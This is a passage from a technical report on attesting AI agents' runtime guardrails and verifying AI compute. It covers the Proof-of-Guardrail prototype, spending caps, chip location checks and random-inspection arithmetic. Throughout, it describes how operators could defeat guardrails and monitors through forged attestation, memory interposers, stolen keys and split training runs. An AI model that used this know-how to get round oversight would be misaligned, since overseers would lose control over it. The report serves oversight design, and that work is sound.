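The benefit of using two vendors depends on how the system combines their machines. Suppose an operator can defeat Intel's protection on one day in five and AMD's equally often, for unrelated reasons. If both machines have to approve an action, the operator can cheat on only one day in 25. If approval from either machine is enough, the operator can cheat on nine days in 25, which is worse than using a single vendor. Similarly, a thief has to break both machines to steal a key that is split between them, but only one if each holds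 a full copy.

The calculation assumes that flaws are unrelated, and many published flaws do affect only one vendor. Foreshadow, ÆPIC Leak, Downfall and the bugs in the TDX module affect Intel's products. CacheWarp, EntrySign, StackWarp, Skyfall, the stolen root key and the three attacks on the start-up process affect AMD's. These are mostly mistakes in one company's circuits or firmware, and using a second vendor would have helped against all of them.

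Intel and AMD share other weaknesses. Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023) observe in *Intel TDX Demystified* that the vendors' designs differ in detail but follow the same principles. Neither company's server chips check that data in memory are current, so The Hacker News lists TDX, server SGX and SEV-SNP as targets of DDRop. Both companies' designs leave memory access patterns visible, and Kisand and Randmets say that some timing leaks affect all modern processors. The flaw in attested connections affects both vendors' machines, and both vendors sign their reports with elliptic-curve cryptography.

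A second vendor therefore helps most against flaws that the companies are willing to fix anyway, and least against those they leave unfixed. For the first kind, it offers protection during the months before a fix arrives. AMD's somewhat better record against interposers is a weak basis for a long-term agreement, because AMD doesn't promise to resist interposer attacks.

Products that look independent may depend on one another. Requiring both TDX and SGX adds little, because TDX attestation depends on SGX, and NVIDIA's GPU protection likewise depends on the main processor's. Two machines with different processors may also belong to the same operator and be in the same room. A two-vendor rule is worthwhile mainly where the operator cannot open the servers, as when an AI agent runs on rented cloud machines, and where both machines must approve anything important.

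## Enforcing runtime limits on AI agents and the Proof-of-Guardrail prototype

Attestation is well suited to an AI agent on a rented server, because an operator who wants to remove the agent's runtime limits usually can't open the machine. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) describes a working system that lets a developer prove that a particular guardrail was running when the agent produced a response. A guardrail is a program that screens what an agent reads, writes and does.

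Proof-of-Guardrail addresses a common problem. A developer offers an agent as a chatbot on a messaging service and advertises its safety measures. Users can't check these claims, and the developer won't publish the agent because its instructions are a trade secret.

### What runs in the TEE and what the user checks

The developer puts the guardrail inside a wrapper program whose code is public, and the TEE measures the wrapper as it loads. The developer then adds the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover, so users can identify the guardrail while the agent stays secret. The wrapper sits between the agent and the language model, which lets the guardrail screen the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and its answers.

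For each response, the wrapper can request an attestation report containing the measurement and a fingerprint of the user's input and the agent's response. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the value anyone can compute from the public code, and confirms that the fingerprint matches the messages sent and received. All this takes about five milliseconds, so software could check every reply.

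Tying the report to the response also avoids some of the problems with attested connections. The developer's own servers can carry the messages, because a response altered on the way no longer matches its fingerprint. The design doesn't try to hide the conversation from the developer, so a connection that ends at the wrong machine does less harm.

Jin and colleagues tried the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Telegram. In their example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token and requests proof with the answer. The agent advises against it and supplies a report. In this version, the report covers the response but not the question, so a third party who later saw the report could not tell what the user had asked.

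The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as its TEE. Unlike Intel's and AMD's products, Nitro Enclaves require users to trust Amazon's hypervisor to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. The adversary is the developer who rents the server, and Amazon attests to the code the developer runs.

### The cost of the proof

The researchers compared the system with the same software running outside a TEE. They used two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

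| Step | In the TEE | Outside it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check by Llama Guard 3 | 0.55 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 30% |
| Response in the safety test | 2.83 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 38% |
| Fact check by Loki | 20.4 seconds | 16.0 seconds | 28% |
| Response in the fact-checking test | 2.41 seconds | 1.93 seconds | 25% |
| Producing the attestation report | 0.10 seconds | – | – |

Times varied a lot between requests, so the percentages are approximate. A person chatting with an agent would hardly notice most of the delay, and the slowest step, fact-checking, is also slow without a TEE.

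The server cost about 18 times as much, $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the whole guardrail and its operating system have to stay in memory. Over 30 days, that is about $138 instead of $7. The difference might matter to a hobbyist, but probably not to a company whose agent spends hundreds of dollars a day.

### What the proof leaves out

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as "proof of safety". A report would be valid even when the guardrail made a mistake, and the guardrails they tested did make mistakes. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Loki did better, catching 81% of the false claims.

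They also point out that a malicious developer can study a public guardrail and learn to defeat it. A financial news agent could then mislead its readers and still present a valid proof. The unmeasured agent might also interfere with the guardrail from inside the TEE. The researchers suggest accepting only written instructions from the developer, with no executable code, and fixing any weakness in the wrapper. They hope that researchers will agree on which guardrails deserve trust, since few users can judge one from its code.

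Another limitation is that the prototype sent text to an outside service for Llama Guard 3's verdict instead of running the model in the TEE. The agent's own language model, GPT-5.1, also ran elsewhere. The attestation report therefore identifies the code that requested the safety verdict but not the computer that produced it. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust that service.

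### Loading a limit, applying it to everything, and designing it well

Suppose a company promises that its agent cannot spend more than $500 a day and offers an attestation report as proof. The promise combines three claims: that the company loaded the code that enforces the limit, that every action the agent takes passes through that code, and that the limit is well designed. Attestation is direct evidence only for the first claim.

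In tests of Proof-of-Guardrail, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail, the attestation report, and the response, and the user's checks caught every attempt. This shows that a developer can't secretly substitute another guardrail or answer. The tests did not examine whether an agent could act undetected by the unmodified guardrail.

To establish that every action passes through the limiting code, reviewers have to read the code and trace the agent's routes to the outside world. Attestation helps indirectly by confirming that the machine loaded the code they read. In the prototype, reviewers can examine the measured start-up script, which isolates the agent from the network and makes the wrapper its only route to a language model.

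But the review can cover only what is inside the TEE. An attestation report can't show whether the operator runs another copy of the agent elsewhere or has given someone else access to the same bank account. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of TEEs for agents, describes how one TEE can enclose an agent, its memory, its passwords and the checks on its tools, but not the outside services those tools reach. If several agents work together, each may have its own TEE, and a verifier also has to check the messages between them. The survey found no established framework that combines these protections and checks.

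*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a different kind of evidence for agents on shared supercomputers. Its system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions fit constraints derived from its authorized job. It also looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster. This evidence about an agent's conduct is closer to what an overseer wants to know than evidence from Proof-of-Guardrail, which identifies the rule in force. But the same questions about coverage and design now apply to the monitor, because AEGIS can check only the actions it observes and somebody has to derive the right constraints.

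Good design is the hardest of the three to establish. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) observe in *Who Governs the Machine?* that a series of steps, each authorised, can add up to an outcome that nobody approved. For example, a cap of $500 a day allows $182,500 a year, and the person who set the daily figure may never have considered the yearly one. The cap also doesn't cover agreements to pay later, so its designers have to decide what an agent with access to email may agree to buy.

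A system can produce a true report and still be unsafe, as a recent incident shows. NEAR AI, a company that sells attested access to language models, was attacked between 6 and 8 November 2026. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), the attacker ran malicious code by exploiting a flaw in the model-serving software inside the TEE, while the TEE itself worked as intended. Outside reviewers had examined every version of NEAR AI's software since July and flagged a related weakness in August, but they missed the two flaws the attacker used.

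### A cap of $500 a day

Where a limit operates matters as much as the evidence for it. For example, an agent that orders supplies for a small company might be allowed to spend up to $500 a day and use four tools, which search suppliers' catalogues, read the company's stock records, send email and make payments.

The operator could enforce both rules in its own TEE. The protected code would add up the day's payments and refuse any payment that would take the total above $500, along with any tool not on the list. Because this code handles the agent's whole request, it could also apply finer rules, such as paying only approved suppliers. But all of this enforcement would then depend on the TEE, as would the running total, which changes throughout the day and isn't covered by the measurement taken at loading.

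Alternatively, the payment service could enforce the cap on its own computers, so a flaw in the operator's server couldn't raise it. But the service can't enforce the list of tools, and its cap applies only to accounts it manages. If the operator can raise the cap in the account settings, the cap protects the operator from a faulty agent but gives an overseer little assurance. An overseer would want to approve any increase beforehand, or at least be notified by the service.

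The operator and the payment service can also both enforce the cap:

| | Operator's TEE only | Payment service only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the agent can spend in a day if the TEE works | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Most it can spend in a day if the TEE fails | Whatever is in the account | $500 | $500 |
| List of tools if the TEE works | Enforced | Not enforced | Enforced |
| List of tools if the TEE fails | Not enforced | Not enforced | Not enforced |

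Capping spending both in the TEE and at the payment service is clearly best, and the payment service's cap is the more dependable of the two. Fabricked, a flaw in AMD's start-up process, stayed confidential for 254 days after AMD learned of it. If an operator had exploited it throughout that time, a cap at the payment service would have limited total spending to $127,000, no more than the agent was permitted to spend. With a cap only in the TEE, the operator could have spent the entire account balance.

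The same approach works for some of the other tools. The stock database can let the agent read records but not change them, and the email provider can restrict whom the agent writes to. Limits enforced by an outside service no longer depend on the operator's TEE. Web searches are harder to control this way because no single service receives all the requests.

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) applies rules, a risk score, proof of identity and attestation to every request, then removes these controls in turn to measure what each contributes. Its rules are simple, but an overseer could reasonably ask an operator for the same kind of test before accepting a long list of safeguards.

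### What each kind of break takes away

Suppose the supply agent's operator presents a valid attestation report, and the overseer later learns that the TEE had a flaw. The overseer has to withdraw different conclusions depending on which guarantee failed:

| Broken guarantee | What the overseer can no longer conclude | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | Only the approved code can use the payment password | The approved code is running unchanged |
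| Forged report | The approved code is running, or a TEE is in use at all | Nothing that depends on the report |
| Altered memory | The code and the day's total are still correct | A genuine chip signed the report |
| Diverted connection | The attested machine handles this agent's requests | Some machine runs the approved code |

A leaked attestation key belongs in the second row, because whoever holds it can forge reports. Altered memory is a particular problem for a spending cap. Even an intact program will fail to enforce the cap if it works from a wrong total, and an attestation report made before the memory was altered would not show the error.

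The payment service's cap still holds under all four breaks, as long as the agent has no other source of money. The cap doesn't protect the list of tools or the approved suppliers, so the overseer would know the most the agent could have spent but not what it had been doing.

### Short-lived permissions

Operators can reduce the harm from a known flaw by giving agents permissions that expire. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a policy they call zero standing privilege, under which a service grants an agent passwords or access rights for a particular task and withdraws them when the task is done.

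Attestation fits into this scheme. Before paying a supplier, the agent's machine would send a fresh attestation report and receive a permission that lasts, say, an hour. When a vendor fixes a flaw and raises the security version, the verifier raises its minimum too. An unpatched machine then can't renew its permission and loses access within an hour, so nobody has to find and cancel old passwords. Secret Network lacked this protection in 2022 because its nodes passed attestation once and then kept the master key indefinitely.

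These renewals give no protection against an operator who exploits a flaw before it becomes known. The machine still passes the verifier's check, so it receives a new permission every hour. Over the 254 days that Fabricked remained confidential, a machine could have renewed its permission 6,096 times. An expiry date does limit an outsider who copies one permission and can't obtain the next.

The benefit also depends on the vendor's response. During a certification gap, a verifier must renew permissions for every machine or for none. There is no sign that this gap will close for interposer attacks or for the stolen root key of AMD's Milan servers.

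Many organisations are far from this practice. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys, which software uses like passwords. The technology for issuing short-lived credentials after checking a machine is fairly mature, but Otsuka and colleagues note that such a credential identifies the running software and doesn't guarantee what it will do next. Permissions are therefore best kept narrow as well as brief, since an hour's permission to spend $50 exposes much less than an hour's access to the whole account.

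### The case for attesting an agent's limits

Despite these gaps, overseers have good reasons to keep attestation rather than rely on outside services alone. Without attestation, an operator can remove a limit by editing a file, and nobody outside the company need ever know. With it, the operator has to defeat the hardware, forge a report or run the agent somewhere else. Each of these takes more effort and probably involves more people who might disclose it. A forged report would also be hard to explain as a mistake.

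Many failures are accidental, and attestation is well suited to catching those. Jin and colleagues include both negligent and malicious developers in their threat model. If a developer updates an agent and forgets to switch the guardrail back on, the system will produce the wrong measurement or no report, and the user's software can detect this immediately.

Attestation also reveals outdated machines. The security version in a report has weaknesses, particularly on Milan servers, but it is better evidence than an operator's promise to install updates promptly.

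The case for trusting a trusted execution environment is strongest when the agent runs on a rented server. A company that rents from a large cloud provider would usually need the provider's help to attack the server, and a provider with no stake in the agent has little to gain from helping. Proof-of-Guardrail uses this arrangement, with users trusting Amazon instead of the developer.

Trusting the cloud provider to guard the hardware is reasonable only while the provider is independent of the agent's developer. A provider that sells the agent, or has invested in the firm that does, is less trustworthy in this role. Some of the largest AI developers run their own data centres, where no independent party guards the hardware.

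In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reaches a similar judgement about a wider set of tools. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing AI systems while they run and found that fifteen already have a commercial basis. But that readiness depends on a cooperative operator and users of modest ability, and Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a state-level operator. The ratings are one researcher's, although a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven tools that both assessed. The ratings support using attestation for ordinary commercial agents, where the operator wants customers' trust and is at most moderately tempted to cheat.

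### Which AI services offer attestation

Several companies now run AI models in TEEs, but they mainly do it to keep users' data private. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as having such systems in production. They differ in how much outsiders can verify:

| Provider | State of the service | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | In use for Apple Intelligence | The service runs in an attestable environment |
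| Google | In use as Private AI Compute | Little, because the software is closed |
| Meta | In use for WhatsApp as Private Processing | Attested, but with the weakness in binding reports to connections |
| OpenAI | In early testing with a small group of customers | Attested environments, according to OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Published a general design | No deployable version in the published design |
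| Cohere | Added to its Model Vault product in September 2026 | Plans to publish the serving software for auditors |

The assessments of Apple, Google and Anthropic come from *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative. Faisal reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) that OpenAI announced its trial on 25 November and has set no date for general release. Kerner describes Cohere's product in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026) as inaccessible to both Cohere and the cloud provider.

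Smaller companies already sell attested access to open models. Phala's *Private Inference* lists services from Phala, Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Privatemode, 0G, Fortanix and Chutes. Customers can often inspect the source code, but few people do so professionally. Miller, who helped break Secret Network in 2022, knows of only one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI's and Phala's services, and of no provider that offers a bug bounty for it.

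A recent case involving Phala shows that buying an attested service isn't enough to keep prompts secret. In November 2026 the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. As a result, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, disconnected three companies, apparently including Phala, which had been handling 40 to 75 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter. Miller reports that the breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE, and argues that the TEE should have stopped the attack if used properly.

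Attested runtime limits are much rarer than attested privacy. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the launch of Opaque Studio, a commercial service for building agents in attested environments. The service is meant to prove that agents comply with policies as well as to protect data. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that follow rules set by the user and are checked separately before they act. Those are runtime limits, but OpenAI's trial of attested computing concerns who can read a customer's data, so taking part would not by itself show a customer that the checks are running. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali of OpenAI argues that attestation can also support safety guardrails.

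## Verifying AI compute when the owner of the chips may cheat

In compute verification, the party under inspection owns the chips, often owns the building, and employs the guards, so no independent cloud provider protects the hardware.

Governments still have reasons to want these checks, because computing power is much easier to monitor and restrict than data or algorithms. Large training runs need a lot of electricity and conspicuous buildings, exporting states can restrict the sale of advanced chips, and the amount of computing a chip does can be counted. The European Union's AI Act already places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in AI. But companies report these figures themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the EU, the United Kingdom and the United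 States has set up an independent technical way to check them.

### What a verifier might want proved

A regulator or treaty partner would mainly want to know how many chips an owner has, where they are and what they ran. Attestation helps with each of these to a different degree:

| Owner's claim | What attestation can add | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "We have 8,000 AI chips" | Each chip that answers is genuine and distinct | Whether the owner has others |
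| "They are all in this country" | A signed and timed reply limits how far away a chip can be | Which building it is in and who can open the server |
| "They ran only approved software" | Reports identify the code that each reporting machine loaded | What other machines ran |
| "We trained nothing above the limit" | Attested code can keep a running total of the work | Training on chips outside the count |

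The last claim is the hardest to prove, because an owner can divide the work. Ansari cites an analysis of BLOOM by the research organisation RAND. Training this language model took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which a developer could in theory have presented as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. If each job ran at a different cloud company, all 58 attestation reports could be accurate and still not show that the jobs were part of one training run.

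A limit on training compute may also fail to fully limit a model's capabilities. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason for longer or try many answers. A verifier who wants to limit capabilities would then also have to know how the owner uses its chips after training.

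### What NVIDIA's GPU attestation covers

NVIDIA fuses secret keys into each GPU at the factory. When a protected GPU starts, it checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware. It can then produce a signed attestation report for the confidential VM on the server's main processor.

The GPU's report describes the GPU and its firmware, but whether the GPU trains a new model or answers users' questions depends on the program that sends it work, which runs on the CPU. Proving what an AI server did therefore requires a report from the CPU, a report from the GPU, and good evidence that both came from the same machine. TEE.fail showed that the link between the two reports can be faked.

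A verifier also has to trust NVIDIA, which installs the keys and signs the firmware. A regulator in the United States may not mind this. But a rival government in a treaty with the United States might worry that Washington could compel NVIDIA to sign false firmware or hand over keys, and the chip provides no evidence against this.

Scale is a further problem. Ansari reports that GPU attestation did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. That observation comes from an earlier paper and describes the Hopper generation, so it may no longer hold for the Blackwell and Rubin chips that NVIDIA now lists as protected. Even with full support, a verifier would need a report from every server in the cluster and a way to check that none was missing.

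NVIDIA designed these features to keep cloud customers' data private, not mainly to resist physical attack by the chip's owner. The same paper quotes another RAND report as saying the features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

### How ready the proposals are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI. A mechanism rated "near-term" needs engineering work but no fundamental research, while one rated "requires R&D" is plausible but lacks a working prototype.

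| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Monitoring of power use | Currently deployable, for rough detection |
| Location checks in software | Near-term |
| Registry of AI chips | Near-term |
| Attested workloads on AI chips | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Proof of how a model was trained | Requires R&D |
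| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

The rating for attested workloads applies to using them on AI chips at the standard oversight requires. Ansari puts attestation built on existing commercial products in the near-term group. No version yet withstands attack by a state that physically holds the hardware.

The table shows that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature, which Ansari calls a structural mismatch. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would then take four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Work that began in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. Ansari alone made the ratings, drawing on published literature and taking the more cautious figure where sources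 disagreed.

### Safety tests inside a TEE

Proving that a particular model took a particular test is a much smaller task than watching a whole data centre. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this when the developer and the auditor distrust each other. The developer doesn't want the auditor to copy the model, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the test questions, since the developer could then train the model to answer them.

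Both parties therefore supply their material to a TEE, which runs the test and attests to the result. Users can later check that the model they are using is the one that was tested. A prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta.

The prototype shows that the procedure works, but a model that passes a weak benchmark still receives a valid certificate. The secrecy of the benchmark questions depends on the TEE, and an attack like TDXRay might reveal them if the developer ran the test on its own server.

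An audit, however, needs only a little hardware for a short time, so the parties can run it on a machine that neither controls, for instance at a cloud company that both trust. Compute verification lacks this advantage because nobody can move a country's entire stock of AI chips to a neutral site.

### FlexHEG and other changes to the chip

Several proposals would build the checks into new hardware. The most ambitious is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, by Petrie and colleagues. Ansari describes it as a "guarantee processor" that sits between an AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All instructions and data pass through it, so it can count operations, record fingerprints of the training data and apply rules to what the chip does. By accounting for everything the chip did, it could also support claims about what the chip did not do, such as any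 training in a given month.

If someone opens the enclosure, sensors trigger deletion of the processor's secrets. The design can also permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. These measures directly address interposers and the other physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models.

Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. They think strong physical protection could take several years. They also doubt that chips will check compliance fully automatically, partly because states would see this as violating their sovereignty.

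The guarantee processor would itself need to be free of serious flaws. Petrie and colleagues recommend building it from open designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that anyone can examine them. That makes sense for an agreement between rivals, who could each review the code. But open code can still be faulty, and MacDonald and colleagues' AI agents found bugs in Caliptra, among other projects.

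Petrie has separately proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would shut down the part of the chip it controls unless it periodically received a new cryptographic licence. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100. Ansari suspects that this transistor budget is too small once designers add defences against side channels and electrical interference. The blocks would also be exposed across the chip's surface, whereas FlexHEG can concentrate its defences in one place. However, this gives FlexHEG a single point of failure, and nobody has yet published how much FlexHEG would slow the chip down.

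A cheaper design would adapt counters that the H100 already has for operations, memory use and power. NVIDIA added them for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers this the weakest of the three designs against an owner who wants to cheat, though it might work for a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative companies.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are closer to use because they rely on a simple physical limit. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the server sent the number, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The true distance is normally shorter, since signals in cables travel more slowly than light in a vacuum and the equipment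 adds delays. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer.

Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari draws on, estimate that a few dozen landmark servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years, which is tiny compared with the price of the chips.

The location check assumes that the signing key has stayed inside the chip. The timing shows how far away the signer is, but anyone with a copy of the key can sign in the chip's place. The check therefore has the same weakness as attestation in general, although it makes honest mistakes and ordinary smuggling much easier to spot.

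It is also imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, except near a border, but not the building, which a verifier worried about interposers needs to know.

### NVIDIA's location software

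On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress, NVIDIA announced that it would expand its export-control compliance programmes. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), cloud companies outside the United States that rent out NVIDIA's GPUs will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips, and the US Commerce Department uses its records in audits. NVIDIA introduced the software in 2025 and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

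Fleet Intelligence estimates a GPU's location from data the servers send and from communication delays, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA has not given a date for the requirement to take effect.

The rule covers "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out GPUs. It is meant to catch chips moved from an approved data centre to a forbidden country, and it should help because a missing chip stops reporting and NVIDIA can ask where it went. NVIDIA says it will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. However, someone who never installs the software sends no data, so missing data is informative only for chips that NVIDIA knows it sold to that customer. The software's reports of where a GPU is are also not evidence of what it computes.

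### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced AI chips exported from the United States. As of 4 December 2026, it was close to becoming law but had not yet done so. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and by July 2026 its supporters were trying to attach it, with two other measures on chip exports, to the annual defence bill. China objected to that move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

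On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that leaders of both chambers had already agreed. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law. The final text was not yet public.

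In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had privately agreed they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. NVIDIA later decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

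The Chip Security Act may require less than its supporters hope. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and lets the department choose among several kinds, including signals from the chip and periodic audits at the customer's site. Newsroom America also lists "company attestations" among the options, meaning statements by a company rather than signed reports from hardware.

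Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can remove evidence of cheating beforehand. The objection is sound, and sampling calculations assume that inspections are random.

For compute verification, the act's main value would be an up-to-date record of where exported chips are. That record could help show whether someone has diverted a chip, but not whether a lawful owner is training a forbidden model on it. The act is also an American law about American exports, and China's reaction suggests that a rival state would not accept it in place of an agreement which that state had helped to write.

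### An owner with years of access

The record of broken TEEs looks worse to a verifier than to a cloud customer. Flaws went undiscovered for a median of about four years, which is a large part of an AI server's working life. The owner can also keep a few servers on old firmware in a room that no outsider visits.

Physical access is the larger problem, because the owner of an AI data centre has it, and Intel and AMD leave such attackers out of their threat models. Some of the people who propose hardware checks take this seriously, and FlexHEG's enclosure is one response. The RAND report on GPU features says that researchers still have to find out whether such mechanisms can stay secure in an adversary's possession. Ansari goes further than most by sorting adversaries into three groups. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for weaknesses in software and firmware.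 Well-funded groups outside government could also attack selected chips physically. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and edit its circuits.

For the third group, Ansari requires hardware to be tamper-evident, not to withstand attack. If a state attacks its own chips, the attack should leave traces that inspectors can find later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards nuclear material the same way. Its seals make it likely that inspectors will notice if a government opens a container, but they don't stop the government from opening it.

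The argument depends partly on scale. Ansari points out that even a state could not practically edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, and considers a back door inserted during manufacture the more serious threat. The point about scale holds for attacks that need a microscope and a skilled operator for each chip, but is much less reassuring about the attacks on server memory. The parts for a DDRop device cost $159, so equipping 50 servers would cost about $8,000 plus some labour. A stolen attestation key is even easier to use at scale. Tamper evidence therefore has to protect the whole server, including the main processor and its memory, not only the AI chip.

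### Seals, inventories and repeated calculations

A verifier can make up for some of these weaknesses without new chips, most directly by using tamper-evident enclosures. Inspectors would examine a server, seal it in a case that shows damage if anyone opens it, and later check the case. Checking the case is far quicker than searching each machine for an interposer, a small device placed among its memory modules. The first examination has to be thorough, because later checks of the case would not reveal an interposer that somebody planted before the server was sealed.

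Seals would make maintenance more expensive. Memory modules and GPUs fail regularly in a large data centre, and each repair would need either an inspector present or a new examination afterwards. An agreement might let owners remove faulty servers freely but require an inspection before they return them to service.

An inventory can help a verifier find chips that never report, which attestation can't do. Ansari rates a registry that tracks each advanced chip from factory to destruction as near-term. It is feasible largely because few factories can make such chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen could make the class of chips the paper considers. The verifier could compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips that report. Those records would be weakest for chips sold before the registry began and chips that a country makes for itself.

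Power use offers a separate check on undeclared sites. A large cluster draws a lot of electricity and gives off heat that infrared imaging can detect from a distance. This can help inspectors find a building but not determine what happens inside, since climate simulations use power in much the same way as AI training. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises a false alarm.

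Repeating sampled calculations is the most useful addition, because it produces evidence about the work itself. During training, the owner saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used between them. The verifier picks an interval at random, starts from the copy saved at its beginning, repeats the training with the same data on a trusted machine, and compares the result with the copy saved at its end. In Shavit's version, as described by Ansari, firmware on the chip would also record fingerprints of the model during training, and inspectors would compare the records from a sample of chips with the declared run. Both sides would agree on a neutral cluster for the repeated calculations, so that the owner doesn't have to send its model to a rival's computers.

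Repeating a calculation would expose a false record even if all the owner's attestation keys were compromised. However, the verifier can only repeat work that the owner has declared. An inventory of the owner's servers narrows this gap. A thousand servers provide 720,000 server-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared work would take about 500,000, the owner has to explain the other 220,000. Power readings can help check a claim that the servers were idle, because idle machines use noticeably less power than busy ones. Protocols for this kind of verification are still immature, and Shavit leaves secure and efficient ones to future work.

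### The arithmetic of inspection

Suppose that an owner has altered 50 of its 1,000 servers and that inspectors open 45 at random. The chance that the first server is unaltered is 950 in 1,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 949 in 999, and so on. Multiplying all 45 fractions gives a chance of about 9% that the inspectors miss every altered server, so they have about a 91% chance of finding at least one.

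The result depends heavily on how many servers the owner needs to alter:

| Altered servers among 1,000 | Chance that 45 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 91% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 1 | 4.5% |

Inspectors would have to open about 375 servers to have the same 91% chance of finding at least one of five altered servers. They could open fewer per visit by returning every month. If they open a fresh random sample of 45 servers each month and the same five stay altered, they have about a 94% chance of finding at least one within a year.

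These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered server they examine. If they do so only half the time, the chance of catching an owner with 50 altered servers falls from 91% to about 68%. The visits must also be unannounced, and the inspectors must choose the 45 servers themselves. An owner who can choose them, or who has a week to remove 50 small devices, faces almost no risk of being caught.

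When an attack such as DDRop requires a device to stay in every machine that issues false reports, random hardware inspection is more likely to catch a large violation than a small one. This suits an agreement about training, because the biggest runs need thousands of chips, and an owner who had to alter every server involved would be likely to be caught. However, an owner with a stolen Intel key can alter one server, remove the device and give false reports for the rest. Inspectors would then be looking for one server in 1,000 that no longer has anything unusual in it. Random hardware inspection does very little against this kind of cheating, but repeated calculations and an honest count of chips still work.

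### What parties could use now

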